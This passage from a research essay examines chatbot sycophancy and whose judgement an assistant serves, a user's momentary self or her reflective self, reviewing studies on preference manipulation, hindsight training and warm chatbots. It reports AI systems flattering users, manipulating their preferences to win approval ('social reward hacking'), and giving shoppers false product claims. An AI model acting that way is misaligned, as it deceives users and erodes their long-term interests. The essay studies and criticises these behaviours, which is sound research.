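Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several ways to find out more. A platform can survey its users, check whether fewer people come back even as visits get longer, or insert a break. Someone who is merely hooked tends to leave at the break, while someone who is still interested carries on. For a chatbot, a survey right after the conversation would be a poor guide because the woman would still be relieved. A break looks more useful, and the chatbot could create one by offering to return to the question of the apology in the morning. If she no longer wanted a verdict by then, anger or impatience probably prompted the request. If she still wanted to hear that she was right, the wish would be harder to dismiss as an impulse.

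Both models rest on the assumption that system 2 should prevail. Peysakhovich says the model gives a clear standard of welfare, provided we treat system 2's utility as the person's true utility. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that one could describe the user as having two inconsistent sets of preferences, but they adopt the long-run self's point of view. The models can therefore help a developer who has already decided to serve the reflective side, but they don't justify that decision.

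Behaviour is an even poorer guide to second-order desires, such as the wish not to want flattery. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, describes someone who skips one video in a social media feed and lets another play for twelve seconds. The platform records the same twelve seconds whatever the reason. He may want more videos like the second. It may have caught his eye although he has no preference between the two, or although he thinks it a waste of time and would rather see more like the first or something else entirely. He may have kept watching because he hated it, or he may not have been watching at all because his wife was talking to him.

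Brown concludes that a system that takes second-order desires into account will have to ask people about them. He writes about recommendation algorithms, and a chatbot is better placed to ask because it is already talking with the user. But he notes that many users see little point in telling platforms what they want. Asking about a desire can also help create it. In another of his examples, a dissatisfied lawyer discovers that she wants to be a painter only when a colleague asks whether she had always seen herself practising law. If a chatbot asked the woman at midnight whether she wanted comfort or an honest opinion, it might prompt a wish for honesty that she did not have before.

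### A charter for several selves

Schrage's *Whose Ally Is 'Your' Agent?*, an MIT working paper from August 2026, argues directly that the user is two principals. It opens with a chief financial officer who, past midnight before an earnings call, clears a queue of seventeen recommendations from AI agents and goes to bed. Schrage worries that a perfectly loyal agent will serve the wrong principal because it sides with whichever self is typing, whereas economists who study principals and agents usually worry that the agent will serve itself.

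The paper builds on Schelling's idea of self-management, but it needs a way to identify which selves exist. Schrage argues that they are "revealed by enforcement", meaning that a self exists only so far as it can constrain the others. The self that appears at midnight counts because it can cancel what was decided in the morning, and the strategic self counts because it makes commitments that still hold at midnight. One could then tell which selves a person has from a record of instructions and overrides, without a psychological theory.

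The test seems to leave out some of the people who most need help. Frankfurt's unwilling addict wants to abstain but never does. His wish doesn't bind his behaviour, so by Schrage's standard no self holds it. Brown's objection also applies, since a log of overrides is still a record of behaviour. It shows that the officer dropped a rule at 11 p.m., but not whether the officer was tired or had learned something.

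A self's ability to bind the others doesn't give it the right to rule them, and Schrage treats authority as a separate question. In Schrage's proposal, the user writes a charter, a set of standing instructions for the agent. The charter has authority because the user wrote it after deliberation, as an explicit commitment, at a distance from temptation, and willing to let later results count against it. Schrage presents this as favouring a procedure over any particular self. In practice, the procedure will usually favour whichever self is calm, as Schelling's boy was when he decided, while warm, to do without the blanket.

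For important tasks, Schrage proposes Reflective Escrow, in which the agent finishes the work but withholds it until the user revises the request. The user has to change an assumption, a criterion of success, a constraint or a trade-off, not just the wording. If the woman's chatbot worked this way, it might hold back its verdict on the quarrel until she had added, say, what her sister would consider a fair outcome. That could help if she had overlooked her sister's side, but if she had already thought it through, it would be an obstacle, and she could get an immediate answer from another chatbot.

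Another of Schrage's examples is an agent that manages supplier contracts. The financial officer has told it to flag any renewal over 5% before accepting it, but at 11 p.m. tells it to push one through anyway. The agent logs the conflict and brings it to the officer's attention, without complying or refusing. Under the paper's sample charter, the officer may reverse earlier decisions, and the agent only has to make clear when this is happening. But Schrage doesn't say what happens to the renewal that night. If the officer can confirm it immediately, the tired self gets its way after one more message, but if the renewal has to wait until morning, the agent has in effect refused.

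Schrage says that the paper borrows the vocabulary of game theory without doing its mathematics, and it reports no data. The paper predicts that over the next decade, people who use agents to avoid deliberating will become more satisfied and productive but lose the habit of revising their own commitments. Satisfaction ratings couldn't confirm that loss, because Schrage expects them to rise. He acknowledges that the measures he offers instead are ambiguous. For example, an officer who accepts sixteen of seventeen recommendations, or about 94%, may be an expert who rightly trusts a good system or someone who has stopped paying attention.

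### When the assistant helps to form the verdict

The discussion so far has taken the user's two sides as given, but an assistant that talks to someone for months can also change that person. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. In a second version, the assistant has learned in training that soothing Alice's worries satisfies her more than encouraging her to eat well. It supports her unhealthy eating, and she ends up truly content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

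In their model, a person's standard of evaluation can change over time. She is in some state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and she scores the same events differently in different states. The assistant's actions affect both the world and her next state. In one example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, but exposure would turn him into someone who does. Showing them to him scores −100 on the first step and +100 on every later step. An assistant that adds up Bob's scores as he gives them will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

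Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | The person at the end | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial | The person at the start | Can lock in early preferences |
| Natural shifts | The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on changes for the better |
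| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, with no influence on her allowed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic | The person now, ignoring all later effects | Still rewards quick influence, such as clickbait |
| Privileged | The person in one chosen state | Someone has to justify the choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | The person in every state she could reach | Often permits only inaction |

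A therapy chatbot that defers to its user's initial preferences could keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought because he approved of them when he signed up, even though such deference looks like the safest option. Deference also does not prevent the assistant from influencing the user. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him into a poet's life, which he will hate, and then keep him there.

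Deferring to the user's final judgement comes closest to the idea of reflective interest, but Carroll and colleagues think it gives an assistant "carte blanche" to influence people. They see a version of this approach in ordinary training on human feedback, where raters judge a reply after it has already affected them. On this account, flattery is one way to change the rater's judgement. That judgement may come only a minute after the reply. Moving it to a week later would allow for second thoughts, but the assistant would still have an incentive to influence it.

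Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, expect the problem to grow as people form lasting attachments to chatbots. They use "socioaffective alignment" to mean aligning a system with a person's goals while allowing for how the two influence each other. They describe a risk of "social reward hacking", in which a system, even if neither it nor the user intends this, uses social cues to shape what the user wants and perceives, earning good ratings or longer conversations at the expense of the user's long-term well-being.

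Kirk and colleagues pose three dilemmas, the first of which is between a user's present and future selves. They ask whether an AI companion should give its user what she wants now or challenge her if that would benefit her later, and how much the later benefit should count. They suggest that a well-designed system could accept some short-term discomfort to help the user grow, for instance by making help slightly harder to get so that users keep their own skills. They would have it use evidence and rational argument to change a user's behaviour if she wants that. They don't say how much weight the future self should get.

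Perhaps users could decide in advance which changes they would welcome. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) point out that people have views about their own tastes. One of the two dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, and would be grateful to a system that changed his mind. Ashton and Franklin want recommendation systems to learn such views and to ask for consent before serving anything likely to change a person's preferences. But they concede that a system might change those views first, and then change the preferences with the user's consent.

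*Constructive Alignment* proposes judging an assistant by the user's final preferences. This rule is open to the same objection, since an assistant could produce the endorsement by which it is judged. Suppose the chatbot takes the woman's side after every quarrel for a year, and she gradually comes to believe that people who upset her don't deserve a second chance. She cuts off her sister, feels better for it, and sincerely thanks the chatbot, which has done very well by the standard of her final preferences.

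The paper addresses some of this by making final endorsement one of five limits on what a system may do in pursuing the user's well-being. Another limit, epistemic integrity, forbids the system to make the user's factual beliefs less accurate. It would rule out telling her that her sister is sure to come round within days if the evidence suggested otherwise. But it would not rule out telling her "you owe her nothing", because that is a moral judgement and the limit applies only to factual error.

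Bounded influence is more relevant. It caps how far and how fast a person's preferences may diverge from what they would have been under some baseline. The chatbot would probably exceed the cap if the baseline is a year of talking to a candid friend, but it might not if the baseline is a year with another flattering chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* does not specify the baseline, the caps or how to measure a change in preferences. The cap would also restrain a chatbot that gradually made her more forgiving.

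A further limit, inner coherence, restricts conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values. It could even make things worse, because once the woman no longer cares about her sister, her wish for validation conflicts with nothing, and the chatbot that wore away her affection has improved her score. The last of the five limits requires a system to keep a person's options open when it is unsure what she really wants. That would count against helping her cut off her sister, at least while the doubt remained.

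The objection therefore defeats any rule that treats final endorsement as sufficient. Endorsement can still be evidence if it doesn't depend on the influence in question. Kirk and colleagues want systems to help users recognise patterns in a relationship that they would not endorse if they knew about them. Someone could tell the woman that the chatbot had sided with her in all forty quarrels, including those where a neutral reader would have blamed her, and then ask her again. Her approval would be stronger evidence if she still gave it, although she would still be someone the chatbot had helped to form.

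### Weighing two verdicts

Suppose we set influence aside and know both verdicts exactly. The chatbot can flatter the woman, be gently candid or be bluntly candid. These invented scores show what each reply is worth to her present self, at midnight, and to her reflective self, after she has thought it over.

| Reply | Present self | Reflective self | Total with weight w on the present self |
|---|---|---|---|
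| Flattery | 10 | 0 | 10w |
| Gentle candour | 6 | 8 | 8 − 2w |
| Blunt candour | 0 | 10 | 10 − 10w |

Flattery beats gentle candour when 10w > 8 − 2w, or w > 2/3. Blunt candour beats gentle candour when 10 − 10w > 8 − 2w, or w < 1/4. Gentle candour is best when w is between 1/4 and 2/3. With equal weights, gentle candour totals 7, while flattery and blunt candour each total 5.

Suppose instead that there is only one woman, with one true ranking, and the chatbot doesn't know which of the two it is. Let w be the probability that the first column is correct. The expected value of flattery is still 10w + 0(1 − w), or 10w, and the other two totals and the thresholds of 2/3 and 1/4 also stay the same. If the chatbot chose gentle candour, nobody could tell from its reply whether it was dividing its help fairly between two principals or allowing for its uncertainty about one.

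The difference would show when the assistant learned something about her. Suppose it starts with a probability of 0.7 that she truly prefers flattery. Flattery scores 7.0 and gentle candour 6.6, so it flatters her. Then she mentions that she wishes her friends were more honest with her. If a woman who truly prefers candour is three times as likely to say this as one who prefers flattery, the odds that she prefers flattery fall from 7 to 3 to 7 to 9, a probability of about 0.44. Gentle candour now scores 7.1 and flattery 4.4, so the assistant would choose gentle candour.

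The remark would have no such effect on a fairness weight. If both women exist and both rankings are known, the chatbot learns nothing new from it. Changing the weight would require a reason to count one of them more. The reflective self may have to live with the consequences for years, which favours a low w, but the present self is asking and only she can consent, which favours a high one. Facts such as how long the regret is likely to last can bear on these arguments, but data about what she prefers will not settle them. If there are two principals, the question Kirk and colleagues leave open, how much the future should count, is a question about this weight.

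The two readings also differ on whether the chatbot should ask her. If she is one principal, gentle candour has an expected value of 7 at a probability of one half. A single question that revealed her true ranking would let the chatbot give the reply she values at 10, so asking is worth up to 3 points. If she is two principals with equal weights, asking gains nothing, because there is no hidden ranking to discover.

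Some rules don't assign weights to the selves. Carroll and colleagues' criterion of unambiguous desirability accepts a reply only if it leaves every self at least as well off as silence would. If silence is worth 5 to each self, gentle candour passes and the other two replies fail. But if the woman at midnight would be fairly content to close the app and go to sleep, so that silence is worth 7 to her, no reply passes and neither self is helped.

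### Theorems about groups applied to one person

Economists have studied for decades how to combine the preferences of many people, and some of their results apply to the parts of one person. The best known is Kenneth Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into one consistent overall ranking while meeting three modest conditions. First, if everyone prefers one option to another, the overall ranking must place the preferred option higher. Second, the overall order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Third, no one person may dictate the result.

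Ian Steedman and Ulrich Krause applied the theorem to a single divided person in a 1986 essay on Goethe's Faust, who complains that two souls live in his breast. The voters are the different sides of the person. The woman, for example, might have three concerns. Her wish for comfort ranks flattery first, gentle candour second and blunt candour last. Her concern for her sister ranks gentle candour first, blunt candour second and flattery last. Her wish for a plain answer ranks blunt candour first, flattery second and gentle candour, which hedges, last. By two to one, her concerns favour flattery over gentle candour, gentle candour over blunt candour, and blunt candour over flattery, so a majority vote among them produces a cycle with no winner.

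The proof works whether the rankings belong to citizens or to moods, but its conditions may be less compelling within one person. Dictatorship is objectionable in a society, but we might just call it self-control when a person lets her settled judgement overrule her other inclinations. Arrow's framework also uses only the order of the options, not how strongly anyone prefers them. The case for gentle candour rests entirely on the strength of the two selves' preferences, but their exactly opposite rankings in the table above would be the same whether gentle candour were worth 9 or 1 to each of them.

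The strength of different people's preferences is hard to compare, but the woman can remember both the relief and the regret. If she can compare them, a weighted total becomes possible and Arrow's theorem no longer applies. But people remember such states imperfectly, and the weights depend on the comparison. If her regret mattered twice as much as the table assumes, flattery would need a w above 0.8 to win. The same is true if w is a probability. Carroll and colleagues mention another difference from groups, which is that the assistant can influence what the later self will want.

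Andrew Critch proved a theorem about a machine that serves several parties with different beliefs. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy would be better for one party, by that party's own expectations, without being worse for another. As Kulveit and Hadshar report the theorem, a Pareto optimal policy must tend over time to favour the party whose beliefs best predict what the machine observes. In effect, each party's weight is multiplied by the probability that party gave to what then happened.

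Suppose the woman's angry side thinks there is an 80% chance that her sister will call by Friday, while her calmer side thinks there is a 20% chance. They start with equal weights. Friday passes without a call, an outcome the angry side had thought 20% likely and the calm side 80% likely. The weights are now in the ratio of 1 to 4, so the angry side's weight, w, falls to 0.2, and the best reply changes from gentle to blunt candour. If the sister had called, w would have risen to 0.8 and the chatbot would have switched to flattery. Both sides could accept this rule beforehand, because each expected its own weight to rise. A weight first set for fairness can therefore respond to evidence if the parties agreed that it should.

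Kulveit and Hadshar call the result "somewhat cruel". The angry side loses influence because it forecasts badly, although it needs comfort as much as before. They add that a part with complicated values may use up its limited effort working out what it wants and have less left for predicting the world. The problem doesn't arise in their toy model because the parts share one picture of the world, so they give every event the same probability and the weights never change. The arrangement also requires both parties to agree at the start, and the woman at midnight can't negotiate with her self of a week later.

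## Experiments that ask for a person's verdict more than once

The woman at midnight can't know what she will think of a reply a week later, but researchers can ask her both times. To show a reversal, they need at least two verdicts on the same reply from the same person. Suppose 60 of 100 people approve of a validating reply on the night, and 60 of a different 100 approve of it after a week. It could be that nobody changes their mind, or that as many as 80 in every 100 do, with 40 coming to regret a reply they liked and 40 coming to be glad of one they resented.

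A person who chooses among chatbots after one sitting gives only one verdict. Asking her about a new conversation each day doesn't show whether her verdict changes either, because if she rates Friday's conversation below Monday's, Friday's may simply have been worse.

Asking a user for her verdict twice, a week apart, can show that she changed her mind without showing why. During the week she learns what happened, her anger cools and she has time to think. To tell which of these mattered, researchers would have to vary information, time and deliberation separately. If they told her how the week was likely to go on the night she first approved, and she withdrew her approval at once, she had made a mistaken forecast. If the forecast didn't change her mind but a night's sleep did, with no new information, the pull of immediate relief would be a more likely cause. If a few guided questions were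 enough to change her mind, she already had the information she needed but hadn't used it. Changes in values are harder to test because researchers can't arrange the events that may cause them, such as her father falling ill.

Some people will also answer differently the second time for no particular reason. Those who gave unusually high ratings tend to give lower ones when asked again, which can look like regret. So one group should answer twice with nothing changed in between.

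### Shoppers who learn what they have bought

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, came close to changing only the information participants had. They recruited 200 people to shop in an online store with the help of a chatbot. Each participant was given a list of products with some details hidden and a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Participants could ask the chatbot about that feature or the price, and could then ask about whichever they had skipped. They then bought a product or left without one, and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5.

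Next, the buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, while the non-buyers learned nothing. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and the buyers chose whether to keep or return the item. The median participant finished the study in just under five minutes.

Half of the participants talked to a chatbot trained in the usual way, on judgements made right after a conversation, and the other half talked to one trained on judgements made with hindsight.

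| Training | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 0.64 |
| Hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

True utility scores the purchase itself. It is 0 if the participant buys nothing and −1 if the product doesn't meet the requirement. Otherwise, it is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. If two televisions are suitable and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one scores 1 and buying the other scores 0.77. The regret rate is based on whether buyers decided to return what they had bought.

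Participants rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, and a developer who used only those ratings would have slightly favoured the one that served them worse. Once participants knew the outcome, the ordinary chatbot's rating fell by more than a point and the other's hardly changed. The standard deviation of the ordinary chatbot's ratings also rose from 0.94 to 1.55, as we would expect if some buyers had just discovered that they had the wrong product while other participants had no bad news.

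The ordinary training had taught models to make false claims about the products. In one conversation with a simulated customer, the shop's data listed two televisions as 8K, at $1,438 and $1,860, but gave no resolution for a third, at $1,010. The chatbot told the customer that the third was the cheapest 8K television, and the customer bought it. In the human study, buyers learned only whether the product met their requirement between their two ratings, so false claims of this kind are the natural explanation for their regret.

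The result fits one principal who made a mistaken forecast. A buyer who needed 8K resolution before the purchase still needed it afterwards. Liang and colleagues had assigned the requirement, so there was little room for a change of values, and the second rating came too soon for a mood to pass. The shoppers also faced little temptation. They liked the false answer because they believed it, whereas the woman might enjoy hearing that she was right even if she suspected that she wasn't.

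### Training with simulated hindsight

The judgements used to train the shopping chatbots came from a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, rather than from people. The model simulated a customer who visited two stores, talked to the chatbot in each and decided what to buy. For ordinary training, the simulated customer then chose the store that had given the more satisfactory service. For hindsight training, the customer chose only after the model had simulated what the customer would find out after the purchase. Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 such comparisons each for shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses, and used them to make the preferred kind of reply more likely.

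They describe the two kinds of judgement with nearly identical formulas:

foresight value = E[U(s; θ)], with s drawn from the customer's beliefs

hindsight value = E[U(s; θ)], with s drawn from the simulation

Here s is the state of the world, such as which television has 8K resolution, θ is the customer's preferences, U is how well the outcome satisfies those preferences, and E is an average over the possible states. A chatbot can raise the first value by making the customer believe something false, but it can't raise the second this way, because the simulation of the product doesn't depend on what the chatbot said about it.

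The two formulas contain the same θ, so the theory assumes a single principal. It also discounts later rewards at a constant rate, which is Strotz's harmony case and rules out present bias. The customer's two judgements can differ only because hindsight corrects her beliefs.

The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that if it looks N steps ahead, the estimated difference in value between two chatbots is wrong by at most

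γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest rewards possible in one step. With a γ of 0.9 and rewards between 0 and 1, the error can be as large as 9 with no hindsight. The limit falls to 4.3 with seven steps and 0.38 with thirty. The buyer of a television can see at once that a feature is missing, but the cost of not apologising to a sister may take months to appear.

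In simulated shopping, ordinary training of one small model produced a satisfaction score of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but a true utility of −0.71. Hindsight training lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised true utility to 0.18. The simulated outcomes didn't need to be very accurate, since true utility still reached 0.12 when the small model simulated them itself.

To check the simulated customers, Liang and colleagues showed each of ten training scenarios to 30 people. The majority preferred the same store as the language model in all ten, and the model's actions matched people's 95% of the time. These results are reassuring for shopping, where a product either has the feature or doesn't. A language model may be a much poorer substitute for someone deciding whether she was fair to her sister, and a majority vote hides disagreement that would matter in such a judgment.

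Satisfied customers can be wrong about what happened to them. In one failure, a simulated customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and the hindsight-trained chatbot said that only the $950 model had them, although a $770 model did too. The customer bought the $950 model, which met her requirement, and the purchase scores 0.81 by the paper's formula. In this version of the training, buyers learned only about the product they had bought, so she would have had no reason to complain. The woman could be in the same position if, a week later, she was glad of the midnight reply only because she had never found out that her sister had been about to call.

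### Liking and wanting over four weeks

An outcome can change a verdict within minutes, but some effects of a chatbot appear only with repeated use. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) followed people for a month. Kirk was also the lead author of the paper on socioaffective alignment.

The trials varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship, for instance by joking, expressing emotions, claiming to have lived experience or showing a personal interest in the user. Kirk and colleagues trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that they added to the internal activations of Llama 3.1 70B. They multiplied the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to get five versions, from cold and formal to very warm. At 0 the model behaved as usual. The method gave finer control than written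 instructions, and users couldn't easily undo it by asking the chatbot to act differently.

3,534 adults in the UK took part. Of these, 2,028 joined a four-week trial with a conversation of five to ten minutes each weekday. The other 1,506 had only one conversation, and 86.5% of them returned for a follow-up about a month later. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person to one version of the chatbot, and to either emotional topics or debates about UK policy. After every conversation, participants rated the chatbot from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it had been.

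In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as engagement ratings fell by 0.17 points per session for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the others. Participants never found the relationship-seeking versions detectably more helpful.

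Participants did become more attached to the warm versions. Each week, they rated how far they agreed that they felt sad the week's conversations were over, which Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. Averaged over the month, this rating was 6 points higher with the warm versions. At the end, people who had used the warm versions also rated themselves nearly 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for their answers at the start. But four weeks with a warm chatbot had no detectable benefit for emotional or social health, as measured by standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, well-being and social connection.

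Kirk and colleagues interpret the pattern using a distinction from addiction research. Liking is the pleasure someone gets from an experience, and wanting is the drive to seek it out or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, but not always, as when a gambler keeps going back to a machine he no longer enjoys. The trial used engagement and likeability as proxies for liking, and separation distress as a proxy for wanting.

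Liking and wanting both rose over the month for 45% of participants. For another 23%, liking fell while wanting rose. Kirk and colleagues calculate that one more person would show this second pattern for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking chatbot instead of a relationship-avoiding one. When they compared warm chatbots used for emotional topics with cold ones used for politics, the figure was one more for every 11.

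These percentages reflect only the direction of each person's trend, so someone whose enjoyment fell slightly can count the same as someone who grew very bored. Separation distress also rose mainly in the last week, so some of the apparent growth in attachment may have been a response to the approaching loss of daily access.

Participants could spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the chatbot before it shut down, which tested their attachment without a questionnaire. 44% did, and participants were about twice as likely to say goodbye as people who had talked to the chatbot only once. The share who said goodbye did not differ significantly on average between the warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one.

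The decline in enjoyment doesn't show that participants changed their minds on reflection. By the twentieth session they were rating a new conversation, and nobody had asked them to judge the first one again. They could have enjoyed later conversations less without thinking any worse of the first. After four weeks, participants on average still found the warm versions more engaging, so their momentary preference had shrunk but not reversed.

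The three-week trial in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* has a similar limit, because participants rated each of its 12 conversations soon after having it.

Wanting isn't a reflective verdict either, since someone who feels sad to lose a chatbot may endorse the attachment or wish she were free of it. She might be what Frankfurt calls an unwilling addict, or she might have made a friend, and her separation distress would look the same in both cases. The trial would be better evidence about the number of principals if participants had reread their first conversation at the end and said whether they wished the chatbot had behaved differently.

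A developer who relied on ratings from first conversations to train a model would overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold. However, steering the model from strongly cold to strongly warm, a slightly wider range than the trial used, also raised its sycophancy score on a separate test from 36.9% to 88.6%. The participants with warm chatbots may have been getting more endorsement as well as more comfort, and we can't tell from the trial which of the two they grew tired of.

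### Reflection without new facts

A person can also revise a judgement by thinking it over, without learning the outcome. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, studied whether guided reflection helps an AI system learn what an individual wants. Their tasks did not involve validation, but the procedure could apply to it.

In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether a blue character was behaving respectfully as it picked apples on a small grid with four orchards, each belonging to a different character. Participants commented on a few examples, and a language model then suggested which features seemed to guide their judgements and which others they might consider. They replied, and could revise their comments if their idea of respect had changed. The system then asked about the example that was hardest for it to classify. The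 dialogue took 16 minutes on average.

Participants next labelled 50 scenarios, and a language model that had read the dialogue predicted their labels on 20 of them. It scored 68%, against 59% for a similar system without the reflective exchange. In the second study, nine people decided what a self-driving car should do when every option would harm someone. The scores were 65% with the reflective exchange and 53% without it, though with so few participants the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 27 points.

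The dialogue seems to have changed what some people asked for. Seven of the 21 participants in the first study went back for another round, as did one of the nine in the second. In interviews, several said the system's suggestions had made them reconsider what respect meant, while others kept their original view.

It is less clear whether reflection improved accuracy by uncovering what people already valued. Participants labelled the scenarios only after the dialogue. The language model may have predicted their labels better because they had explained themselves more fully, or because they had adopted some of its suggestions. Blair and colleagues would have needed labels from before the dialogue as well to distinguish these explanations. The problem resembles Brown's example of the lawyer who discovers only when someone asks that she wants to paint.

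The same doubt would apply if a chatbot helped the woman to reflect. It might ask what she thinks sisters owe each other, suggest that she seems to care most about who started the quarrel, and mention that some people care more about who is hurting. If she then asked for candour, the change could come from her settled judgement or from the chatbot's influence. Researchers could test this by giving some people suggestions that favour candour and others suggestions that favour validation. If people followed whichever suggestions they got, their new verdicts would be weak evidence of their reflective interest.

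### Asking again after days or weeks

No 2026 study appears to have asked people to rate a piece of advice or validation when they received it and then judge it again days later, though some recent trials come close.

Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. Some versions personalised their replies, using either a survey or summaries of earlier conversations. After the last session, participants said how much they regretted sharing information or the decisions they had made during the study. Personalisation made no detectable difference to their answers. Because participants gave only one overall answer, the study can't show whether anyone came to regret advice they had liked earlier.

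By the end of the five days, participants also found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots. If a few days of conversation can shift such attitudes, a later verdict on a chatbot may partly reflect standards people acquired while using it. But every participant used a chatbot, so the shift may have had other causes.

The timing was better in an earlier trial. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025), in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes and rate the conversation, then contacted them again two to three weeks later. About 75% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships reported following the chatbot's advice, but they were no better off in the long run than people who had chatted about their hobbies.

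A person can follow advice without endorsing it. The woman might follow the midnight advice, refuse to apologise and regret it. Her well-being doesn't show whether she endorses the advice either, since she could be unhappy about the estrangement and still think the chatbot was right.

*Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026), a trial of a chatbot that helps people rethink their beliefs after a breakup, comes closest to a repeated verdict. Right after the session, 61.7% of the chatbot's users reported a sudden insight or "aha moment", compared with 19.3% of a control group. A week later, the figures were 55.7% and 22.8% among those who responded. The small drop suggests that the sense of insight lasted, but the percentages don't show how many people changed their answer, and those who had come to think less of the chatbot may have been less likely to respond. The chatbot was also designed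 to change how people saw their breakups, so the results may not apply to one that tells users they were right.

### A test that could separate the explanations

A more decisive test would first ask participants, while they are calm, whether they would want a chatbot to confirm or question their side of a conflict. When a real conflict later arose, they would describe it to the chatbot, which would be randomly assigned to confirm or question their side, in the same warm tone either way. They would rate the reply immediately.

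The researchers would then divide the participants into four groups. The first would rate the reply again after an unrelated task, to show how much ratings vary by chance. The second would first read how similar conflicts had turned out for earlier participants who had received the same kind of reply. The third would answer guided questions that contained no new facts before rating the reply again. The fourth would wait until the next morning and rate the reply again before any contact with the other person. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* lists reflective prompts and warnings about consequences as untested remedies, and the second and third groups would test something similar.

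The table gives the likely results for someone who got a validating reply and approved of it at first.

| Explanation | Wish before the quarrel | After reading how such conflicts turn out | The next morning, with no news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken forecast from missing facts | Either | Withdraws approval | Still approves |
| Mistaken forecast from anger | Questioning | Withdraws approval | Withdraws approval |
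| Present bias | Questioning | Still approves | Withdraws approval |
| Changed values | Confirmation | Still approves | Still approves |
| No real conflict | Confirmation | Still approves | Still approves |

The last two rows are the same, so the researchers would have to ask again after a month or more, when participants were calm and knew what had happened. Someone whose values had changed would then reject the reply, and someone with no real conflict would still approve. No participant could be in every group, so the test would show how common each explanation was without necessarily explaining any one person's regret.

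The wording of the later question would matter. By then the relief is over and the harm may still be growing, so a participant may give the relief too little weight, just as she may have given it too much at midnight. The researchers could show her what she wrote that night about how she felt, then ask what the chatbot should have said, all things considered. If they asked only whether she was glad now, they would favour her later self before seeing any results.

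The chatbot could also keep shaping her views during the month. To limit this, the researchers could pay some participants to stop using AI assistants until the final question. This seems feasible, since 2,895 people in the experiment in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) were willing to give them up for $40 a week. But those people may be less attached to chatbots than most. And if abstaining makes people less lonely, as it did according to the title, it would change participants' mood before the final question as well as prevent further influence.

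A test like this need not be very large. Suppose 10% of people changed their verdict after the unrelated task and 25% did so after reading how similar conflicts had turned out. With about 100 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. Luettgau and colleagues kept about 95% of their 2,302 participants until the follow-up, although their study, unlike this one, did not have to wait for participants to have a quarrel.

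## Experiments on what validation does and whether people choose it

No one has yet run that test, but two large research projects have covered parts of it. Both randomly assigned people to chatbots that did or did not take their side, then measured how people judged themselves, their relationships and the chatbot.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in Science, first compared 11 language models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice. The human answers came from professional columnists and from highly rated replies on Reddit. GPT-4o labelled each answer according to whether it explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do, explicitly rejected it, or did neither. The endorsement rate is

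endorsements / (endorsements + rejections),

which leaves out every answer that took no explicit side. The human advisers' rate was 39%.

In one of the paper's three collections of messages, the models affirmed users' actions 87% of the time on average, which was about 48 percentage points above the human rate, or 2.2 times as often. The abstract states that they did so "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* repeated the figure as "49 percent more likely". A relative increase of 49% would put the models' rate at only about 58%. The Decoder read the chart correctly, giving gaps of 38 to 55 points for individual models. The 49 may be an average over all three collections, since the other two gave figures of 51 and 47.

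Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first released the work in October 2025 as a preprint with the same title, which gives the counts behind these rates. Most answers from both people and models took no explicit side. Counting those answers, the models endorsed the user's action about 25% of the time and rejected it 3% of the time, while the human advisers endorsed it 12% of the time and rejected it 19% of the time. The models would have been unlikely to tell the woman who asked about her sister at midnight that she was wrong.

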